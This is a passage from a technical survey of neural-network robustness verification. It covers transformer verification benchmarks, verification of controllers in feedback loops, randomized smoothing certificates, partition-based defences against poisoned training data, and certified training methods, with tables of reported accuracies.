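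The vision transformers are closer to the threat that most robustness research considers, since every value in the image can change. They use the same basic architecture as language models but are much smaller, with two or three layers. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, also replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the allowed change is 1/255 instead of the usual 8/255. Transformers also contain curved functions, so splitting a range makes the bounds tighter but never exact.

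The verifier ACT reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties, but this is weak evidence that it did. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images for which an attack succeeded, so a verifier that wrongly declared every property proved would probably go undetected. Other tools' scores were scaled against ACT's result, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark to 61.5.

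Even the share of problems settled can understate or overstate what verifiers can do. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that a simple method could verify, so the remaining ones are harder than average. But a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half the participating teams vote for it, which favours problems that existing tools can handle. Neither the 94% overall rate nor the 61.5% rate on transformers is an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a network from a real product.

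Some tools offer statistical guarantees for networks that exact methods cannot handle. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode that runs the network on sampled inputs and derives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. For any architecture, the computation required depends on how long the network takes to run. But this type of guarantee concerns the average case, not the worst case that an attacker looks for.

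### Controllers in a loop

The ACAS Xu proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. They don't show that two aircraft will stay apart, because each one changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results from a separate competition for systems with this kind of feedback.

To verify a control loop, a tool starts with the set of all possible initial states. It bounds the controller's outputs for that set, uses the equations of motion to bound the states at the next step, and repeats. Any looseness in the bounds at one step enlarges the set used in the next, so errors can build up even when each step is fairly precise.

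One of the 12 benchmarks is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons each. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the tool must prove that the distance stays safe for five seconds. All four participating tools proved this, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

A drone with 12 state variables was harder to verify. The controller must bring it to a target height within five seconds and keep it there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to split the initial states into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank each initial range to a hundredth of its original width.

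No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit, but CORA's bounds on the craft's position grew until they were useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the curved speed limit, since the controller and the equations of motion are fairly simple.

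The aircraft benchmark in this competition, VerticalCAS, uses nine small networks to advise a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below a second aircraft for ten seconds. The pilot can respond to most advice with one of several accelerations. The tools couldn't efficiently follow every sequence of responses, so they used a fixed rule for choosing the acceleration.

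When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, the tools proved safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest together, only the slowest descent was safe. The violations are real because each uses responses that the rules allow. The proofs don't rule out a violation if the pilot varies the response.

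The largest controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The organizers reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the four tools reached essentially the same verdicts as the year before. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on one pendulum problem falling from 40 minutes to 14.

A proof about a control loop also depends on an accurate model of everything around the network. In one benchmark, a controller balances a pendulum and updates its output every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the controller meets its specification. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the specification.

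## Certificates from voting: random noise and divided training data

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common answer, and derives a guarantee from the size of the majority. It treats the network as a black box, unlike branch and bound, which follows a calculation through every layer and so needs an amount of computation that depends on the network's internal structure. Randomized smoothing therefore works on networks far too large for exact verifiers. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues introduced the method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest guarantee it can give.

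### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier. To make a noisy copy of an image x, a computer adds an independent random number to each brightness value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label that f most often gives to noisy copies of x.

Let p be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy. If p is more than 1/2, g gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of x smaller than

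R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.64 when p = 0.9, but only 0.013 when p is a bare majority of 51%.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can change about 416 values by 8/255 each within a radius of 0.64. The noise is much larger. With σ = 0.5, it typically moves an image of 150,528 values an ℓ2 distance of about 194. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these large random changes drown out the attacker's small one.

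### Why the radius holds

Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "pig", and an attacker then changes the photograph by a distance r. The noisy copies now form a cloud around a different centre. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so "pig" should keep most of its votes. The proof bounds how many votes it could lose.

All we know about f is that it labels 90% of the old cloud "pig", so consider the worst case, an f that labels as little of the new cloud "pig" as possible. This f gives the label to points that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows exactly which points these are. If all points are ranked by the ratio of their density in the old cloud to their density in the new one, f labels them "pig" from the top until they make up 90% of the old cloud.

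For two bell-shaped clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the attacker's move. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, with "pig" on the side of the original photograph. To contain 90% of the old cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64 from its centre. Moving the centre a distance r towards the boundary reduces the share of "pig" to

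Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

A move of 0.3 leaves "pig" with 75% of the votes, and a move of 0.64 leaves it with half. Any other f that starts at 90% gives "pig" at least as many votes after the same move, so the guarantee also holds for the real network. Since the worst f is a possible classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from σ and p alone.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

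1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the commonest label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound, a number that exceeds the true p in at most one run in 1,000.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the label may have won the first vote partly by luck, and using the same copies to estimate its share would overstate it. If the label gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the bound falls to 0.867 and the radius to 0.56.

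Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the true p could still be as low as 0.999931, because 0.999931^100,000 is about 0.001. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999931) is about 3.81, the certified radius can't exceed 3.81σ. This limit applies even to a classifier that gives every image the same label, whose true radius is infinite. Certifying 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ about 24 million.

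### How this differs from a deterministic proof

Unlike a sound verifier, smoothing has a stated error rate. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents networks with deterministic certificates, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable when a guarantee must be absolute. An attacker who can submit the same input thousands of times might eventually obtain a false certificate. But with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the certified radius only from 0.63 to 0.62.

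The certificate applies to the voting classifier g, not to the original network f, so a product that runs f once on each image gets no protection. The product must answer by vote, although choosing a label takes fewer noisy copies than certifying a radius. In one ImageNet test by Cohen and colleagues, voting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions by making a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the vote almost even. The system then gives no answer instead of a wrong one, but this could still disable a service.

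The main drawback is cost. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a GPU.

### Denoisers and results on ImageNet

The theorem holds for any f, but an ordinary network can't recognize objects through heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of such training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, usually resized to 224 by 224 pixels. With σ = 0.5, smoothing a network trained only on clean images gave an accuracy of 0.4%, compared with 56.5% after training on noisy images.

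Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this training by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. An existing classifier then labeled the cleaned copies. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from a previous best of 57% to 71.1%.

A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues used only one. This leaves the picture blurrier but closer to the original than the full process, which often adds false details and sometimes produces a different object. With very heavy noise, even one step can produce the wrong object, which may explain why the method did worse than some earlier ones at a radius of 3.

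Later work has tried to correct this weakness. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to represent clean and noisy versions of an image similarly, so it needs no separate denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) keeps the denoiser but searches for noise that makes its output as misleading as possible, then trains the classifier on that output.

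The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at different ℓ2 radii.

| Work | Images tested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | not given |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

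Each entry in a row uses the noise level that worked best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves the whole row. With σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues' classifier labels 82.8% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, but it certifies nothing at 1.0. With σ = 1, its certified accuracy is 13.1% at a radius of 3, but its accuracy on unaltered images falls to 60%.

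The highest figures are the least certain because they come from only 100 test images. With that few, a result of 74% is consistent with a true value from about 65% to 82%, so it doesn't establish an improvement over 71.1%. Chance alone can't easily explain the lead at a radius of 1.5, but the classifiers and denoisers also differ, which can matter a great deal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, reported 53.0% at that radius, while Lei and colleagues got at most 28.2% when they ran the same method with another classifier.

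The main advantage of Lei and colleagues' method is speed. With 10,000 noisy copies, their smaller network certified an image in 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for Carlini and colleagues' method on the same GPU. Another diffusion method took more than 52 minutes.

Lin and colleagues went further and replaced the noisy runs with an approximation. They treat the network as roughly linear around the image, calculate how noise would spread its scores, and draw 100,000 samples from the resulting distribution. This took 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5, and they report a certified accuracy of 58.2% at a radius of 0.5. But their confidence bound covers only sampling error, not the difference between the approximation and the network, which appears to be large. For networks trained without noise, their method gives an accuracy of 67.0% before any attack, while running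 such a network on noisy copies gives 0.4%. If both figures concern the same network, as the comparison implies, the reported certificates don't describe how the smoothed classifier votes.

*RRISE* (2026) instead trains a second network to predict the vote, then uses a separate set of images to correct for that network's errors. The correction is statistical and depends on new inputs resembling those images, but an attacker's inputs may not.

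### Why smoothing is weak against ℓ∞ attacks

The certified region is a ball in ℓ2 distance. An ℓ∞ attacker who may change each of n values by ε can move an image an ℓ2 distance of up to ε√n, which is about 12.2 for an ImageNet photograph at the usual limit of 8/255. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius can't exceed 3.81σ, so covering this attack would require σ to be at least 3.2. Noise that strong, more than three times the whole brightness range, would make most photographs unrecognizable.

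Conversely, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to a third of a brightness step. Even a radius of 3 covers just under two steps.

This difference is easy to overlook when comparing results. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 or 0.15 against ℓ2 certificates of the same radius. An attacker who can alter 25 measurements within that ℓ∞ limit could move the input five times as far in ℓ2 distance as the certificate covers.

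Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other perturbation sets. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for ℓ∞, any noise that works for every base classifier must also grow in proportion to √n in nearly every pixel. Cohen and colleagues point out that a classifier can tolerate more noise at higher resolution. For example, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-pixel-wide image into a 56-pixel-wide one and cuts the noise to a quarter. A classifier could therefore tolerate four times as much noise at the higher resolution and certify four times the ℓ2 radius. But √n is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ guarantee does not improve.

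### Dividing the training data

Voting can also protect against poisoned training data. Adding noise to the whole training set works badly because it contains far more values than a single image. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, report that one such method, applied to 13,007 images of digits, certified a total change of at most 2 pixels across the entire set. Their own method divides the data instead:

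1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. A computer trains a separate model on each group.
3. All k models vote on each new input, and the commonest label wins.

The rule that assigns each example to a group must depend only on that example, so that inserting one can't move others to different groups. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each group and fix the random numbers used in training. An attacker who inserts or deletes one example then changes one group, one model and at most one vote.

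Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 31 for "pig", 12 for "dog" and 7 for other labels. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from "pig" to "dog". After 9 such examples the vote is 22 to 21, and "pig" still wins. A tenth could make it 21 to 22. The vote therefore withstands any 9 insertions or deletions. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the vote withstands only 4 alterations.

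This certificate has no error rate, because nothing is sampled. It also puts no limit on the content of a poisoned example, which may be any image with any label. The cost is that each model learns from very little data:

| Data and number of groups | Examples per group | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
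| MNIST, 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half the test images are both correctly classified and certified. No vote can withstand more than k/2 poisoned examples, so a larger k raises that limit. But on CIFAR-10, 250 groups did worse than 50 because the individual models were too weak to produce large majorities. Nine examples are only 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the attackers who made SpamBayes useless controlled 1% of its messages.

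The guarantee improves greatly if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images and use labels only from its own group. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, this version classified 89% of test images correctly and, for at least half of them, withstood 392 changed training labels.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also defends against backdoors planted through training data, provided the trigger would not fool the models without the poisoned examples. A certificate for the image with the trigger then shows that the vote can't change unless the number of poisoned examples exceeds the certified limit.

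*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models, according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If this is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. Better protection would have to come mainly from models that need less data.

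### Exact certification of training

Levine and Feizi's method changes how a model learns, and its certificates can be too cautious, since a poisoned example may not change any vote. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues instead analyze ordinary training. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one mixed-integer program. A solver then finds the most damaging attack and proves that none is worse.

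This is harder than verifying a trained network because the weights are also unknown. Each product of a weight and an input is now a product of two variables, so the program needs quadratic constraints as well as linear ones.

Sosnin and colleagues tested models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On one problem with 100 examples, the solver could prove which attack was worst within an hour only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it still gave a valid limit on the damage. In every experiment, earlier methods for certifying ordinary training could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%.

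The results hold for one set of starting weights and one order of the training examples, and each poisoned example must have the same position in that order as the one it replaces. Voting certifies deep networks trained on 50,000 images without analyzing the training steps, but it can guarantee very little on CIFAR-10.

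## Training networks so that they can be verified

Training strongly affects how easily a network can be verified. A network can resist every attack anyone has tried and still be practically impossible to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 networks with the same seven-layer design. The first had ordinary adversarial training against changes of 2/255. It classified 73.26% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, but a complete verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500. The second network, trained to be verifiable as well as robust, had a slightly lower accuracy under attack of 70.71%, but the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images.

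For most of the first network's images, both the attacks and the proof failed, so the network isn't necessarily vulnerable. Adversarial training only lowers the loss on the altered images that an attack finds. It doesn't favour stable ReLUs or tight bounds, so the verifier has too many cases to check.

Certified training optimizes networks to be easier to verify. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, notes that certificates based on bound propagation require an extra loss term during training. Builders therefore have to plan for verification before training.

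### A loss computed from bounds

The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, depends on how far the correct label's score is ahead of each other label's score. If mᵢ is its lead over label i, then

loss = log(1 + sum over all wrong labels i of e^(−mᵢ)).

The loss is close to 0 when every lead is large, and grows as any lead shrinks or turns negative. Certified training computes a verified loss by using bound propagation to find a lower limit on each lead over the whole perturbation set, then putting those limits into the formula in place of the leads.

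Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, explains how this relates to adversarial training:

loss under an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

The loss found by an attack can be too low because the attack may miss the worst image, and the verified loss can be too high because the bounds may be loose. If the verified loss of an image is below log 2, or about 0.69, the sum in the formula is less than 1. Every limit is then positive, so the bounds alone certify the image.

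The small network from the earlier sections computes y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.4, where y is the correct label's lead over one other label. The true minimum of y is 0.4, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.51. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of −0.6, so the verified loss is 1.04.

That limit is 0.4 minus the weight on h₂, since h₂ can be as large as 1. If training reduces the weight from 1 to 0.3, the limit rises to 0.1, and interval arithmetic proves the property without case splitting. But the network's output, which used to level off at 1.4, now keeps rising to 2.1. If the task requires the output to level off, this change makes the network less accurate.

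### Interval training step by step

Most certified training uses interval arithmetic, which needs only about one extra run of the network per image. It usually proceeds as follows:

1. Choose starting weights that stop the intervals from widening too fast from layer to layer.
2. Warm up by training on the ordinary loss for a few epochs, which are full passes through the training data.
3. Raise ε gradually from 0 to its final value. Over the same period, shift from the ordinary loss to the verified loss by minimizing κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss, with κ falling from 1 to 0.
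4. Continue training at the final ε.

The gradual start is necessary because intervals can widen greatly in an untrained network. Durand illustrates this with a square that each layer rotates by 45 degrees. The square never changes size, but the upright box that bounds it becomes √2 times as wide at each layer, because each new box must contain the whole previous box after rotation. After ten layers, the box is 32 times as wide as the square.

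If training began at the full ε, the verified loss would be huge, and the easiest way to lower it would be to shrink the weights until every label had nearly the same score. With ten labels, equal scores give a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, whatever the attacker does, but they make the network useless as a classifier.

Sven Gowal and colleagues, who introduced interval training in 2018, raised ε over hundreds of epochs. Later researchers found better starting weights and shortened the schedule, and many dropped the gradual change in κ. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that dropping it was a mistake. Their automated search for training settings got better results when the ordinary loss kept some weight for longer.

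### Mixing an attack with the bounds

Pure interval training makes networks easy to verify but costs a lot of clean accuracy. Newer methods combine it with adversarial training. The simplest is MTL-IBP, which minimizes

(1 − α) × loss under an attack + α × interval loss.

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is interval training. In the small network, if the attack finds the true minimum and α is 0.1, the combined loss is 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 1.04, or about 0.57.

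The combined loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it can't certify the network by itself. It doesn't need to, because a separate verifier checks the network after training. Branch and bound can also prove properties that interval arithmetic can't, so training only has to produce a network that the verifier can verify.

A very small α can be enough. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tested values of α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 in a similar loss, using TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but dropped sharply once the interval loss had too little influence.

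SABR, another popular method, applies interval arithmetic to a smaller box around an adversarial example, inside the perturbation set. The intervals start narrower, so less error builds up in later layers. The bounds cover only part of the perturbation set, so again a verifier has to check the whole set after training.

The two 2026 methods also use a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the new network learns to imitate. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to match, on an attacked image, the probabilities that the teacher gives for the original. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, instead matches the values that feed into the last layer. Both methods keep an interval loss so that the new network, unlike the teacher, can be verified.

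### Why looser bounds often train better

Networks trained with the two-line bounds of CROWN usually do worse than those trained with plain intervals, even though CROWN's bounds are tighter and therefore closer to the true worst case. To explain this, Melis and colleagues cite Nikola Jovanović and colleagues' 2022 paper *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, which argues that tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimize.

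The small network shows how a discontinuity arises. The original CROWN gives h₁ a lower line of slope 1 because u is at least as large as |l| (both are exactly 2), and the limit on y is −1.6. Subtracting a tiny constant from s makes |l| slightly larger than u, so the slope changes to 0 and the limit jumps to about −0.6. The interval limit stays close to −0.6.

Gradients do not reflect such a jump, so a training step that should lower the loss can raise it. Searching for the best slopes, as α-CROWN does, removes this particular jump but adds computation to each training step.

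Training with interval bounds also makes them tighter. The bounds are loose when effects along different paths through the network cancel. The interval loss penalizes this cancellation, so training favours weights that avoid it. Melis and colleagues cite work by Yuhao Mao and others that found this tightening in networks trained with interval bounds but not in networks trained without them.

This advantage applies only to training. As De Palma notes, complete verifiers use tighter bounds.

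### Limits of interval proofs

Avoiding cancellation restricts what a network can compute, but interval arithmetic can still, in principle, certify an accurate classifier. Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box of inputs are within δ of the function's true range on that box. These bounds are approximate, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier result that single-neuron relaxations can't give exact bounds for the maximum of two numbers.

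But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, or that the network will be small enough to use. The proof builds the function from many local bumps on a grid, and for an image with thousands of values, even a coarse grid has far too many points.

But Matthew Mirman and colleagues later proved that, for any network that classifies as few as three points, there is a valid robustness specification for those points that interval arithmetic can't prove. They also showed that interval proofs fail for networks with one hidden layer on some sets of points, even when the required radius leaves space between the classes.

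Both results can be true because the network is chosen at a different stage in each. Baader's theorem starts with a tolerance and shows that a suitable network exists, while Mirman's starts with a network and shows that some specification defeats it. Neither theorem establishes how much accuracy interval training must lose on real photographs.

### Networks that cannot stretch distances

Builders can also make a network verifiable through its architecture. One way is to use only layers that never increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, which means that each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 too, because its constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If an attacker moves an image by a distance r, the list of scores therefore moves by at most r.

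Let m be the lead of the highest score over the second highest. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower the first by m/2 and raise the second by m/2. This moves the list of scores by

√((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2.

The label therefore can't change if r is less than m/√2. A lead of m = 1 certifies a radius of about 0.71, which can be computed from one ordinary run of the network. Unlike randomized smoothing, this method doesn't use sampling, so the certificate has no error rate.

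The same calculation is of little use for an ordinary network. If each of ten layers can double distances, the network might stretch them by a factor of 1,024, and a lead of 1 would certify a radius of only 0.0007. Multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't help, because it scales the lead and the Lipschitz constant equally.

Designers can keep the Lipschitz constant at 1 by using rotations and reflections as the weight matrices, since these preserve ℓ2 distance exactly. The ReLU never increases distance but can shrink it, so designers often replace it with activation functions that preserve more of the signal.

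This approach scales much further than branch and bound. *LipNeXt* presents such networks with more than a billion weights, compared with 138 million for VGG-16, trained on ImageNet. However, an ℓ2 certificate gives only weak protection against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly, for the same reason as in randomized smoothing.

SortNet is designed for ℓ∞ attacks. It replaces weighted sums with functions based on ℓ∞ distance, the simplest of which is

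max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ|, plus a constant.

If each unit in a network outputs the largest difference between its inputs and its weights, changing every input value by at most ε changes each score by at most ε. The label therefore can't change if the highest score leads the next by more than 2ε, which is 16/255 when ε is 8/255. However, most weights receive no gradient from a given image because only the largest difference affects a unit's output. Melis and colleagues mention this as an obstacle to training such networks.

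### Current results

The table compares the main approaches at the usual ℓ∞ perturbation limits. Ladner and colleagues report the MTL-IBP figures for CIFAR-10, and Kaulen and colleagues report the figure for TinyImageNet. The adversarially trained networks are De Palma's teacher networks, and their certified accuracy was measured on only the first 500 test images.

| Test and limit | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
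|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial training | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | not given | 66.04% |
| | SortNet | 67.72% | not given | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
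| | MTL-IBP | 57.19% | not given | 35.49% |
| | SortNet | 54.84% | not given | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial training | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | not given | 30.67% |
| | SortNet | 25.69% | not given | 18.18% |

At 8/255, certified accuracy for CC-Dist and AD-CERT is within about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy under attack, so better verifiers could raise it by no more than that. Any large improvement would require more robust networks.

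SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, but at smaller limits it does much worse than the ReLU networks trained with mixed losses. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist averages 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy, even though each value can change by only 1/255.

Small differences between the leading methods mean little, because the same method can score differently in different experiments. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings chosen for AD-CERT, and its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with 64.43% in De Palma's experiments. Better settings can matter more than a new method. Kaulen and colleagues searched for better settings for SABR and raised its certified accuracy on TinyImageNet from the 20.46% in its original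 paper to 28.86%, and its clean accuracy from 28.85% to 40.61%.

They argue that researchers should compare methods over the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy instead of at one point. On TinyImageNet, for example, one SABR network has 42.10% clean and 27.42% certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP network in the table has lower clean accuracy but higher certified accuracy, so neither network is better for every purpose.

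The same comparison shows little progress at 8/255. With careful tuning, plain interval training reaches 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy. AD-CERT, which is eight years newer, improves certified accuracy by only half a percentage point and clean accuracy by less than three.

Even these figures are probably too high. Researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to make their results comparable. When they instead set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose, test results were worse at 2/255 for every method and almost always worse at 8/255. Training on fewer images might explain part of the drop.

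### Is the loss of accuracy inevitable?

De Palma's teacher and student have the same architecture, so comparing them can separate the effect of verifiability from that of other differences. At 8/255, the student's accuracy is 23 percentage points lower than the teacher's on ordinary images, but only about 5 points lower on attacked ones.

The student and its teacher are also both far behind the leading network on RobustBench, which keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with the teacher's 41.62%. Most of that gap comes from the leader's larger network and much larger training set. Nobody has shown that certified training would benefit as much from greater size. In Ladner and colleagues' results at 8/255, a wider version of the MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 34.60%, slightly lower than the standard version's.

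Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable for any classifier. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which can be above zero if identical inputs sometimes have different labels. An attacker can raise this minimum. Suppose there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, with the cats spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a line and the dogs between 1 and 2. A classifier with its boundary at 1 makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs. But if an attacker can move any input by 0.1, every animal within 0.1 of the boundary can be misclassified. These animals make up 10% of the total, and moving the boundary doesn't lower the error rate under attack.

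Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun applied this idea to photographs in 2024 and estimated that no classifier could exceed about 67.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The best result in the table, 66.04%, is close to that limit. But the limit should apply to true robustness, proven or not, and De Palma's teacher network keeps 73.26% accuracy under attack at 2/255. The top RobustBench model does about as well against changes four times as large. Unless AutoAttack misses many adversarial examples, the estimated limit is too low. Such an error is plausible because the limit depends on an estimate of how images with thousands of values are distributed.

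The evidence suggests that much of the current loss in accuracy comes from making networks easy to verify rather than from making them robust. No one has yet proved how much of that accuracy better training or verifiers could recover.

### When certified training is not enough

Certified training makes networks much easier to verify, but verification can still be slow. For the 2026 verification competition, Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, based on six networks trained with MTL-IBP. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, and those alone took about 830 hours.

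The timeouts were unevenly distributed:

| Test and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
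| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the wide network has higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy than the standard one. It could still be more robust, because verification timed out on some images. If it were robust on all of them, its robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network. A builder who needs certificates today would still choose the standard network, because a verification that times out provides no guarantee.

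The benchmark contains 60 of these checks, ten per network, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to finish. Ladner and colleagues warn that better training has limited practical value if establishing the guarantees takes an unreasonable amount of computing.

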